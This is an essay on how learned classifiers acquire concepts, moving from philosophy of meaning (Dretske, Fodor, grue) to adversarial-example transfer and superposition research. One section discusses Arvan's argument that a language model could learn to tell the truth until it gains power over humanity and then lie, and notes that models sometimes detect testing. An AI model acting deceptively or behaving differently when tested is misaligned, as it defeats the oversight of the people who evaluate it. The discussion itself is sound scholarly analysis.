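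Fodor's more damaging objection concerned what would have happened if the odd case had come up during training. A cow wandering past on a dark night just before the learning period ended would have caused H. The learner was therefore already disposed to respond to both horses and cows on dark nights, and it was an accident that no such cow appeared. On what grounds can we say that it learned "horse"? Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach "horse" doesn't help Dretske, because he wanted to explain meaning through causes alone, and that intention already has a meaning.

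For a machine, the answer to Fodor's question depends on whether the odd case comes with a label. If the engineers had shown the recognizer a molecular smiley near the end of training without a label, just to see the score, the recognizer would have scored it high. By Fodor's reasoning, it had therefore learned the wrong concept, "smile or molecular smiley". If they had instead trained it on the molecule as a negative example, the weights would have changed, perhaps enough to lower the score.

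When the scorer with three weights is tested on the input (0, 0, 1) without a label, it gives 0.3 in run A and −0.4 in run B, and neither run changes. If the same input is instead a training example with the label 0, at a step size of 0.1, it shrinks the third weight by 10% each time it appears. After 50 appearances, run A's third weight has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.0015. We would ascribe a different concept to each run based on the unlabelled test, but the same response to molecules to both based on the labelled one.

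Engineers can appeal to the teacher's intention without circular reasoning because, unlike Dretske, they are not trying to explain where all meaning comes from. But the intention does not establish which failure occurred. Cummins mentions a fuel gauge attached to a tank full of water. The gauge misrepresents the tank as full of fuel because its function is to indicate fuel. In the same sense, a high score for a molecule is an error because the designers built the recognizer to find smiles. It would be an error in this sense whether the recognizer had extrapolated the right concept badly or learned the wrong one.

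The learning period also fails to separate happiness from smile shape. If all the happy people in the training photographs had curved mouths, and nobody else did, a high score carried the information, with probability 1, both that a person was happy and that their mouth was curved. Dretske's rule is to choose the piece of information that is not contained in any other, which amounts to the most specific. That excludes "smile or molecular smiley", because it follows from "smile". But the rule also wrongly favors "happy person with a curved mouth" over "happy person", because it is more specific. A recognizer that had learned the more specific concept would be right to reject happy people with straight faces.

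### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, first published in 1987, bases the meaning of H on how its causal connections depend on each other now, regardless of how the animal learned. Cows on dark nights cause H only because they look like horses. If horses did not cause H, cows wouldn't either. But if cows stopped causing H, say because the animal learned to tell them apart, horses would still cause it. So H means "horse" if it is a law that horses cause H, and if other things' causing H depends on that law but not vice versa. Fodor added that the dependence must hold at a single time, because otherwise an animal that had learned about horses by watching cows would have a concept of cows.

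For the smile recognizer, the theory again seems to favour an extrapolation failure. A molecular smiley gets a high score because it has a curve like that of a smiling mouth. Further training might teach the recognizer to reject molecules without changing its scores for people. If the engineers instead removed its response to the curve, people and molecules would both lose their high scores.

Cummins objected that Fodor's comparison breaks the two connections in different ways. Horses produce a horsey look, which produces H, and cows produce the same look at night. To break both connections together, we have to cut the link between the look and H, but to break only the cow connection, we have to cut the link between cows and the look. If we cut the same kind of link in both cases, the asymmetry disappears. Cutting the link between the look and H stops both animals from causing H, while changing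 either animal's appearance leaves the other's effect intact. Cummins admitted that he could not refute someone who simply stipulated a different cut for each half of the comparison, but he doubted that such a tricky condition could be what makes H mean "horse".

A related objection, which Fodor himself discussed, reverses the verdict on the recognizer. Suppose horses cause H through a single visual appearance. If we cut the link between that appearance and H, horses no longer cause H, but if horses came to look different, the appearance would still cause H. By Fodor's conditions, H means the appearance and not the horse. Similarly, if the recognizer relies on one curve, its high scores mean "curve of this shape", and it has learned a wrong concept. Real perception uses many appearances and sounds, but this is a bigger problem for Fodor, because there may then be no single connection on which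 all the others depend.

A purely arbitrary error causes a different problem. If we set run A's first two weights to zero, the scorer no longer responds to happiness or to mouths, but it still gives (0, 0, 10) a score of 3. The score for molecules never depended on the score for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Adams and Aizawa made the same point about brains in 1994. A microelectrode or a drug could trigger a state even if the things the state is supposed to be about played no part. Fodor's condition on the other causes then fails, so a high score has no meaning under his theory. He can account for mistakes that resemble the right answer, but the clearest extrapolation failures don't resemble it.

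### Naturalness and probabilities

David Lewis proposed a different solution in 1983. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that where use leaves several candidates, a word or thought is about the most natural one. This principle selects addition over quaddition because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction". For the same reason, it selects "horse" over "horse or cow on a dark night" and "human smile" over "human smile or molecular smiley", so counting the molecule is again a mistake. But "curve of this shape" has no disjunction and could well be more natural than "happy person", so Lewis's principle may favour the wrong concept that engineers are most worried about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian also doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.

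Better statistics might not help either. Roche and Sober examined eight theories that derive a state's content only from probabilities and causal relations, along with 240 combinations of them. Some of these theories can yield "dog" rather than "dog or fox at a distance" as the content, and others can yield the dog rather than the pattern it produces on the retina, but none can do both.

One of the eight theories shows why this is hard. Under this theory, a high score means whatever guarantees a high score. If every smiling person gets a high score but only half of the molecules do, the theory correctly allows "smiling person" and rules out "smiling person or molecule". But people affect the score only through the pixels of their photographs. If a smiling person guarantees a high score through a certain type of pixel pattern, that type of pattern guarantees it too, so the theory gives no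 basis for choosing the person over the pattern as what the score means.

These theories conflict partly because they rely on different hypothetical changes, and nobody can repeat an animal's upbringing to test them. Engineers can make many of the corresponding changes to a scorer. They can retrain it with another seed, add the molecule with a minus label, disable its response to the curve, or cover the mouths in the photographs. Each change has a definite result, but even when all the results are known, the theories may still disagree about whether the scorer "has" the intended concept. That disagreement probably doesn't concern any further fact about the scorer. An engineer can use the results to predict or repair its scores.

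### Arvan's sceptical argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that such results can never be enough. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025) summarizes an argument he had published in the journal *AI & Society*. People can put a language model into an endless variety of situations, so the number of functions it might have learned is in effect infinite, and any set of tests covers only a tiny part of those situations. His example is a function that tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies. This function fits all the evidence from before that date as well as "tell humans the truth" does. He thinks studying the inside of the network does not help, because researchers can only observe it under a limited range of conditions. He concludes that developers cannot know whether a model has learned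 a misaligned version of its goals until it misbehaves.

The date in the example has passed, and no language model gained power over humanity that day. That rival can no longer cause harm, but a rival with a date in 2027 fits all the evidence so far.

Arvan is right that the evidence never excludes every rival. It does not follow that the rivals are likely, any more than Yudkowsky's count of concepts showed that real learners choose badly. The argument also applies to everything else that people learn from experience, including Arvan's own remedy. He recommends controlling AI as societies control people, through police, military and social practices that deter bad behaviour. But everyone who has ever responded to deterrence might, as far as the evidence goes, be following the rule "respond to deterrence until 2027". (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has complained about fully general arguments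 of this sort.)

A scorer also differs from an emerald because it can change its behaviour on a certain date only if its input reveals the date. A recognizer with fixed weights, whose sole input is an image, gives that image the same score in 2026 and in 2030. A language model may find the date in its prompt, but testers can write a false date there, whereas nobody can examine an emerald in 2030 ahead of time. Arvan reasonably answers that language models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them, and that no safety test has put one in actual control of critical infrastructure. These are serious problems for testing, but they come from the abilities of particular models and the limits of particular tests, and would be just as serious if the number of possible functions were finite.

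### A theorem about sparse hypotheses

A better reply to the sceptic would be to state conditions under which success in training carries over to new kinds of input. Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem of this sort. They treat each input as a list of n features and call a function k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. They measure how flexible the permitted functions are by their VC-dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way.

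Let f be the true labelling, and suppose that it is k-sparse. Let d be the VC-dimension of the permitted functions of k features. The learner receives m examples drawn independently from the training distribution D, where

m ≥ C · ((d + k log n) / ε) · log(1 / (δε))

and C is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted k-sparse function h that labels all the examples correctly will agree with f on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs from any new distribution D′, provided that D and D′ have the same joint distribution on the features that f or h uses. On all other features, D′ can differ from D in any way whatever.

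The proof starts from standard learning theory, which shows that h rarely disagrees with f on D. Whether they disagree on a given input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. Those features are distributed the same way under D′, so disagreements are exactly as rare there. The term k log n accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter, and it grows slowly with the number of features, n. With k = 5, going from 1,000 features to 2,000 adds only about 3.5 to the sum d + k log n.

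The theorem assumes that the true labelling is sparse and among the permitted functions, that the labels contain no errors, and that the same labelling holds in the new distribution. It also assumes that the learner finds a sparse function that fits, by some unspecified method. Aaronson and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. In one version, D and D′ only need to overlap on the relevant features. If no event with a probability of at least ε under D′ is more than ten times rarer under D, roughly ten times as many examples are enough. Another version allows labels that no permitted function fits perfectly, but gives a weaker bound on the error.

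To apply the theorem to grue, they give each object two features, the time t and a variable e that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The label is 1 for green and 0 for blue, and all the training examples come from before a time T. The green rule is f(t, e) = e. The grue rule gives e before T and 1 − e from then on. Both fit the examples, but the grue rule uses two features, so a learner restricted to one feature (k = 1) cannot choose it. The green rule uses only e, so the theorem covers objects from after T as long as the proportion of emeralds to sapphires stays the same. With k = 2, the learner may choose the grue rule, which also uses t. The training and test examples do not overlap in t, so the guarantee does not apply to that choice.

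The overlap has to include the features that the learned function uses, even if the correct labels don't depend on them. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The network may have learned a rule that swaps the two labels when that pixel is yellow. This rule labels every training photograph correctly but gets every photograph with a yellow top-left pixel wrong, although the cats and dogs have not changed.

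The result is more worrying for the scorer with three features, if we use yes-or-no labels instead of numbers. A one-feature rule that fits the training examples can't use x₃, which is always zero there and so can't separate yes from no. That removes the arbitrary scores for molecules. But "x₁ is high" and "x₂ is high" both use one feature and both fit. If the learner picks the curve of the mouth, the guarantee covers only distributions in which happiness and curved mouths go together as they did in training, so it doesn't cover polite smiles. In this example, a preference for sparse rules prevents the extrapolation failure but not the wrong-concept failure.

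Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on census data. They trained a simple linear classifier on 2024 records from California to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, and tested it on Texas. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 columns it used. With about 100 columns, balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes) was 87.6 per cent in training and 86.8 per cent in Texas. With about 700, it rose to 88.1 per cent in training but fell to 77.3 per cent in Texas. The denser classifiers used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. The researchers point out that this fits the theorem but does not test its conditions, because they compared the columns one at a time and did not know which features the true labelling depends on.

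### Who chooses the features

Goodman would have asked why t and e are the features. We can replace e with e*, which equals e before T and 1 − e from then on. The grue rule is now f(t, e*) = e* and uses one feature, while the green rule needs both, so a learner that prefers sparse rules will choose grue. The theorem is still true, but if emeralds stay green, the true labelling is not 1-sparse in the new features, so the theorem does not apply with k = 1. Aaronson and colleagues accept that the result depends on the choice of features. They start by assuming that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as the channels of sight and hearing.

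They do remove some of the arbitrariness. A second group of theorems covers functions of the form g(Wx), where the matrix W reduces the n features to k weighted sums. Rotating the features, as the first layer of a neural network might, leaves this form unchanged. For these functions, the known bounds on the number of examples grow in proportion to n instead of its logarithm. But no rotation turns e into e*, because that change flips e at some times and not at others, so the grue puzzle remains.

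An image recognizer's input features are pixels, and neither a smile nor happiness depends on just a few of them. Engineers could apply the theorem to features that the network computes in its later layers. But training produced those features too, and if one of them responds to happy people in all the training photographs, the engineers still have to find out whether it tracks happiness or smiles.

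The theorem is a general answer to Arvan, since it gives conditions under which finite evidence supports conclusions about inputs unlike any in the training data. But his own example does not meet those conditions. No training example comes from a model that really holds power over humanity, so there is no overlap on that feature. Engineers might one day show that what a model has learned does not depend on that feature. The guarantee would still fail if the intended concept does depend on it, which is probably the case, because an action that is harmless from an assistant with no power may be bad from a system that controls the electricity grid.

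## Whether errors carry over between models: the adversarial-example experiments

A stable rival concept should reappear after retraining, so engineers can look for one by showing a misjudged image to a second, separately trained scorer. If the second scorer makes the same mistake, researchers say the error transfers, and it probably has a common cause in both scorers, such as a pattern in the data or a bias in the training method. If the second scorer gets the image right, the mistake was an accident specific to the first scorer.

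Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples. Researchers have known for over a decade that an example made to fool one network often fools others, even ones with different designs that were trained on different photographs. If these errors were accidents of individual networks, it would be odd for separate networks to share them.

### Training on altered photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks share non-robust features. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they count a feature f as useful if it goes with the label on average, so that E[y·f(x)] is greater than zero. The feature is robust if this remains true after an adversary has made the worst small change δ to every input:

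E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not, and whether or not people can see it.

To test the idea, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They then picked a wrong class t for each training photograph x and searched for a slightly altered version that the classifier would assign to t:

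x_adv = the x′ within distance ε of x that minimizes L(x′, t)

Here L(x′, t) is the classifier's error on x′ if the label is t, and ε is small enough that people hardly notice the change. A photograph of a dog altered towards "frog" still looked like a dog, but Ilyas and colleagues labelled it "frog". They trained a new classifier on only these seemingly mislabelled photographs, then tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

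One version of the experiment picked the wrong class at random for each photograph. The other used a fixed rule, which assigned every dog to the class "frog", for example. Both versions were also repeated on a reduced form of ImageNet.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
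| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is the more surprising one, because the training photographs that look like dogs are all labelled "frog". A classifier that learned only from what a person can see would call ordinary dogs frogs and get almost nothing right. The new classifier must therefore have learned from the tiny alterations, and the pattern it learned to call "frog" must also occur in real photographs of frogs. This means the alterations did more than exploit an accident of the first classifier.

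This points to a wrong-concept failure. The first classifier relied partly on a pattern that occurs with frogs in natural photographs, and it relied on that pattern again when someone added it to a photograph of a dog.

The experiment also tests whether a new model can learn anything useful from the errors. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target photographs. The first network's adversarial examples most often misled the designs that learned the most from these photographs. We would expect this if transfer comes from features that the networks share.

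### Alterations that mislead only one network

Nakkiran replied a few months later with adversarial examples that behave quite differently. He trained one network f as the target and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, that differed from it only in their random starting weights. His search then lowered the sum

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where y is the correct class. The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one. He tested the results on a freshly trained network that had played no part in the search, and then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. In the L-infinity version, no pixel value could change by more than 8/255 of its range. The L2 version instead limited the square root of the summed squared changes.

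| | Usual method, L-infinity | Nakkiran's, L-infinity | Usual method, L2 | Nakkiran's, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Misleads a fresh network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| After training on the altered photographs: correct on ordinary ones | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| After the same training: gives the shifted label (dog → frog) | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

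An accuracy of 2.5 per cent is far worse than guessing. The classifier had learned to associate the visible content of images with the wrong labels, such as "frog" for dogs, and it applied these labels to 75.9 per cent of ordinary photographs. It had learned nothing from Nakkiran's alterations that would counteract this.

So accidental errors exist very close to ordinary photographs, and a search that avoids the common patterns nearly always finds one. Nakkiran built his examples not to transfer between models, so his results don't measure how often the usual search finds accidental errors. He concluded that whether adversarial examples are accidental depends on how one looks for them.

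Nakkiran also constructed a task whose data contain no non-robust features. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when he trained a ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, until it matched the given labels on 99.9 per cent of 10,000 training images, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to change its answer abruptly between very similar images. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust.

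Retraining on the squares would presumably produce another fragile network each time, even if the particular errors differed.

### Leakage and copying

Robust features explain some of the random-target result. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a small alteration can move it by only 0.1. The feature is robust because the alteration cannot reverse it. When researchers assign the targets at random, the feature is initially unrelated to the new labels, but pushing it 0.1 towards each target creates a faint correlation that a new classifier can learn. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*, using ten linear features that provably withstand small changes. After training on the random-target set, a classifier that used only these features reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. (He compares this with a total of 88 per cent, which is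 the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3 per cent, so the effect could account for a larger share than he suggests.) On the fixed-target set, the same method gave 6.81 per cent, which is below chance, because the robust features there point to the wrong class and a push of 0.1 cannot reverse them.

The fixed-target version also helps with a weakness in the definition of useful, non-robust features. A second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that meets this definition. An adversary could reverse only the useless part of the mixture. A classifier trained on fixed targets would then attach the useful part to the wrong class and fail on ordinary photographs. The actual classifiers got 43.7 per cent right, so such mixtures cannot be the whole explanation.

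Eric Wallace, another commentator, thought that the second classifier might be copying the first, because the first had in effect chosen the labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that the experiment also works when the two classifiers have different designs, so the second cannot be copying the weights of the first. It could be copying the features that the first uses, but that is what they had claimed. If those features were accidental, copying them would not have helped the second classifier with real photographs.

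Ilyas et al. accepted Nakkiran's result and said they had never meant to rule out accidental errors. They claimed that removing those errors would not eliminate adversarial examples. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples fell on their trend line, since the examples neither transferred nor taught a new network anything useful. They added that their fixed-target classifiers followed the alterations more than the visible content. Nakkiran's L2 figures support this (33.2 per cent against 27.3), but his L-infinity figures contradict it (23.7 against 40.4), so the result depends on the kind of alteration.

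### Measuring the mixture

By the end of 2019, it was clear that both kinds of error exist. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often the usual search produces each. They first repeated the older experiments. Classifiers trained on random targets reached 62.0 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, and those trained on fixed targets reached 33.4 per cent. With Nakkiran's method, the figures were 11.3 and 7.8 per cent.

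For each network they attacked, they trained four more with different seeds and compared the average output of the four before and after each alteration. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between ordinary photographs from the two classes. A value near 1 means the alteration changed the other networks' average output about as much as replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a frog. A value near 0 means it affected only the attacked network.

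Of the successful adversarial examples, 39.6 per cent had values below 0.1 when no pixel could change by more than 3/255, but only 0.2 per cent did when the limit was 8/255. Accidental errors seem to need smaller changes than shared ones, and the usual search mostly exploits shared patterns once the limit is high enough. But an alteration can move the other networks' outputs without changing their final answers, so it does not follow that nearly all the examples at 8/255 transfer.

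The two kinds of error also differ in how easily they disappear. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Afterwards, 95.1 per cent of the usual adversarial examples kept the wrong label that the attacker wanted, while 85.7 per cent of those made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label.

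They then tried sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model to keep its error low even if its weights shift a little. At 3/255, the share of successful examples with values below 0.1 fell from 39.6 to 16.2 per cent, while the average L2 change needed to exploit shared patterns stayed at 0.38. So the method removed many of the accidents but didn't make the shared errors harder to produce. Weight decay had a similar effect on the small linear scorer, where it corrected the third weight but not the other two.

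Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuum, and they warn that their measure may not work where separate training runs perform very differently. They also compared networks of the same design, so a shared error might come from the design rather than the photographs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) gives some reason to suspect this, because transfer in its benchmark was notably high within some families of networks, for example from a small vision transformer to a larger one. Before attributing an error to the data, an engineer should therefore also test it on a different design.

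### Superposition

The 2019 experiments showed that networks share errors but did not show what happens inside a network when a small alteration misleads it. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 dimensions can keep 20 features completely separate by giving each a direction at right angles to the others. If most features are absent from each input, the layer can store 100 features by letting their directions overlap slightly.

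*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows how superposition can make small networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. The networks compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the reconstructed value of the first feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). An ordinary input contains few features, so the ε terms add little error. But an attacker can change all the features at once and choose the signs so that the errors add up. If 100 other features each overlap with the first by 0.1, changing each of them by 0.05 moves the first by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5.

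In these networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. More data would not necessarily help, since overlapping features can be the best solution even with unlimited examples. The network trained on Nakkiran's squares, by contrast, was vulnerable because it fit errors in a finite training set.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They varied how often features occurred in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. When features were rarer, superposition increased and the networks generally became more vulnerable. When they trained the same kind of network on adversarial examples, superposition fell.

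Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild another network's internal activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more resistant networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated about 2.8 times as many features as clean ones in the last stage of the network. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that superposition caused the errors.

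A later paper, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025), complicates the ResNet18 evidence. It also used sparse autoencoders, but to count how many separate features a layer effectively carries. Training on adversarial examples reduced this number when the task was hard or the network small, and increased it when the network had spare capacity. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. A network can therefore become more robust while its superposition increases, at least by this measure.

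*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with the older account. It uses a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stand for the non-robust features. After training on adversarial examples, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting tested. However, the setup more or less guaranteed this result. At one setting, the attacker's total allowance is about 1.3, while no weak feature exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could easily overwhelm any of them. The experiment shows that the two accounts are compatible, but not that real non-robust features are like the weak ones in this network.

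### Shared errors without a rival concept

If overlaps between features cause the errors, separately trained networks could share errors because their features overlap in the same way. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that correlations in the data can force networks into the same arrangement of features. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one of several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence, so the researchers can work out the correct answer for any altered input. In the main example, the network has to fit seven classes into two dimensions.

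When the evidence for different classes occurred independently, each training run arranged the seven directions differently, and only 5 per cent of adversarial examples transferred. When classes occurred in pairs, 33 per cent transferred. In a third version, the classes formed a circle and neighbours tended to occur together. All the runs then produced nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent transferred. The arrangement may be rotated from one run to the next, but this doesn't affect transfer, because the best alteration depends only on the angles between the directions.

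Even 98 per cent transfer doesn't establish that the networks all learned some rival pattern, like the one that goes with frogs, though an engineer who saw it would probably conclude that they had. In this task, evidence for one class never counts towards another. The networks treat it as if it did because they have fewer dimensions than classes, and they all make the same mistakes because the data lead them to fit the classes into those dimensions in the same way. When Stevinson and colleagues gave a network as many dimensions as classes, without adding new labels, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

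The networks share a rival concept only in the sense that "the smallest weights that fit these 300 examples" was one. Whatever their compressed arithmetic computes is stable and predicts their errors, but nobody would find it by asking what else the labels might have meant. In the third version, neighbouring classes go together, so a neighbour's evidence may be a real, if weak, clue. But the networks don't seem to use it as one, since we would then expect them to keep using it when they had enough dimensions.

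The learnability test only partly solves the problem. In the row of weights (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), the best attack on the first feature changes both that feature and the ones that overlap with it. A new network trained on such attacks can learn something true from the first entry, even if the overlaps caused much of the error. Gorton and Lewis explain the 2019 relabelling experiment this way. Its success shows that the alterations contained useful patterns, but not that those patterns caused the whole error.

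It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. The overlaps between classes were similar from seed to seed. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89, but the network's accuracy was only 58.7 per cent. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3 per cent and the correlation fell to 0.16. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay raised the correlation to 0.79 by making the networks use fewer dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but that other causes exist.

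A failure to transfer can also mislead researchers if they attack the wrong part of the network. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares changes to the input image with changes made directly to a ResNet18's internal activity. The image changes transferred well between networks, but the internal changes hardly transferred at all. Two networks can compute almost the same function with differently arranged internal activity, so a change that means "frog" inside one may mean nothing inside the other. Researchers therefore need to give networks the same inputs to find out whether they share a concept.

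### Artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner had objected early on to the choice between treating non-robust features as real and treating them as accidents. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he suggested that some are artefacts, systematic patterns that arise when a method of processing is applied to a certain kind of data. A lens flare in a photograph is an example. It shows where the light was, but there was no bright disc in the scene. People who know how lenses work can ignore the flare, remove it or use it to locate the sun.

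Shared interference fits this description well, although the evidence for it came later. It depends on both the data and the compression, it recurs from run to run, and researchers can predict it once they know how the features are arranged. Buckner's idea is also useful to engineers because it leads them to look at how an error arises. In the toy task, knowing the cause led directly to a repair.

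His proposals for recognizing artefacts are less convincing when applied to scorers. One is to analyse the same data with many different methods and trust the patterns they all find. That would catch a quirk of one design, but if every practical network has to compress its features, they may all produce the same artefact. Another is to change the pattern and see whether anything else in the world changes. Adding the invisible frog pattern to a dog does not produce a frog, but neither does putting the dog in front of a green pond, and the green background is an ordinary, visible feature of many frog photographs. The test shows that neither pattern makes something a frog, but not which of them is an artefact.

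Buckner accepts that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose, since a film director may want lens flares. A scorer's designers want it to track the intended concept, so they would want to remove both artefacts and misleading real features. They would remove an artefact by changing the network or its training, and a misleading real feature by changing the examples.

Correcting for an artefact may also be harder here than in photography. A photographer can usually correct for a known lens flare because nobody arranged the scene to make the flare as bad as possible. But a program that searches for high scores will tend to find the inputs on which the correction fails.

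## What an input optimized for the highest score shows

Input optimization is the most direct way to run such a search. A researcher freezes the weights of a face classifier, starts from an image of random noise, and repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the face score fastest. With an ordinarily trained classifier, the search usually ends at a pattern that looks like noise to people but may score higher than any photograph.

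It is tempting to conclude that the classifier never learned what a face is. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Optimizing an image against the face classifier yields something that is not a face.
2. So the classifier departs from the human concept of a face.
3. So it never learned that concept.

Step 2 follows from step 1, because the classifier gives a high face score to a non-face. Step 3 needs a further premise, that anything that has learned a concept applies it correctly to every possible input. This premise assumes what is in dispute, because it rules out extrapolation failures. It would also imply that people lack the concept of a face, since they see faces in clouds and electrical sockets.

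One could weaken the premise to require correct scores only on inputs that a search can easily reach. That is a sensible requirement for a scorer that someone is about to optimize against. But then "it never learned the concept" means little more than "do not optimize against it", and an engineer still doesn't know whether to repair a wrongly learned concept or a badly extrapolated one.

### How a small error becomes a bad optimum

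A linear scorer shows how little has to be wrong. Let the intended concept be x₁, which has a standard deviation of 1 across natural inputs. There are 10,000 other features, independent of each other, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. Training has got x₁ exactly right but left a small weight on each of the others:

f(x) = x₁ + 0.02 · Σ sᵢxᵢ

where each sᵢ is either 1 or −1. On natural inputs the small terms mostly cancel, and the typical error is 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02. Nobody would notice that in a test.

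Suppose a program searches all inputs of length 10 for the one with the highest score. That input points in the same direction as the weight vector, which has length √(1 + 10,000 × 0.0004) = √5. It therefore has x₁ = 10/√5, or about 4.5, and each of the other features is about nine standard deviations from zero. Its score is about 22.4, of which 17.9 comes from features unrelated to the concept.

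This is either an extrapolation failure or a wrong-concept failure, depending on whether the signs sᵢ change with the random seed. The optimum looks equally bad in both cases, so we can't identify the failure by looking at it. A retrained scorer with the same signs also gives the input 22.4, while one with unrelated signs gives it about 4.5 because the 10,000 small terms cancel again.

A good-looking optimum doesn't prove that the model learned the right concept, either. Suppose a smile recognizer has learned the shape of a smile rather than happiness, and a program searches only realistic portraits for the one with the highest score. It might return a portrait of a miserable person with a very wide polite smile.

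### The dispute about generated faces

Much of the recent argument about optimized faces goes back to Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), which lists gaps in the usual case that advanced AI threatens humanity. Among other things, Grace disputes Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. He had argued that an AI whose goals left out a single component of human value, such as boredom, might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment.

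Grace answered that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But programs that learn from photographs do not leave off the nose. She showed eight portraits, not hand-picked, from a website that generates pictures of people who do not exist, and all of them looked normal, though she admitted she had once seen a face made of neon green goo. She wrote that a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose.

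Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked, replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He explained that AIs can work out what a face is, but if you ask them for the "faciest possible thing", the result doesn't look much like a human face.

One commenter found this confused. He thought a machine-learning researcher would take Soares's request to mean the most probable face according to the generator, and he posted one, which looked ordinary. If Soares meant the image that maximizes a classifier's face score, the commenter said, nobody used these models that way. Ege Erdil, a researcher who had criticized Grace's post in a recorded conversation, answered that people avoid the technique because they know it gives unrealistic images. His point was that this failure illustrates the danger of connecting a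 powerful optimizer to a model that is not robust to unfamiliar inputs.

Erdil is right that a technique's popularity doesn't affect whether a scorer would remain reliable under it. But his point requires only step 2 of the argument. Searching for inputs that maximize a scorer's output can be dangerous whether the scorer has learned the wrong concept or extrapolates the right one badly, and his remarks about faces apply in either case.

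Grace's faces came from the generator of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, the generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. As another commenter observed, she never claimed that the discriminator, or any face classifier, would remain accurate under a search for its highest-scoring input. Her pictures are good evidence that learning from many examples does not drop a feature that every example contains. They do not rule out a rival concept, because a rival can include everything that the intended concept includes. For example, every photograph of a smiling person contains the shape of a smile, and a generator that had learned only to draw smiles would draw them very well.

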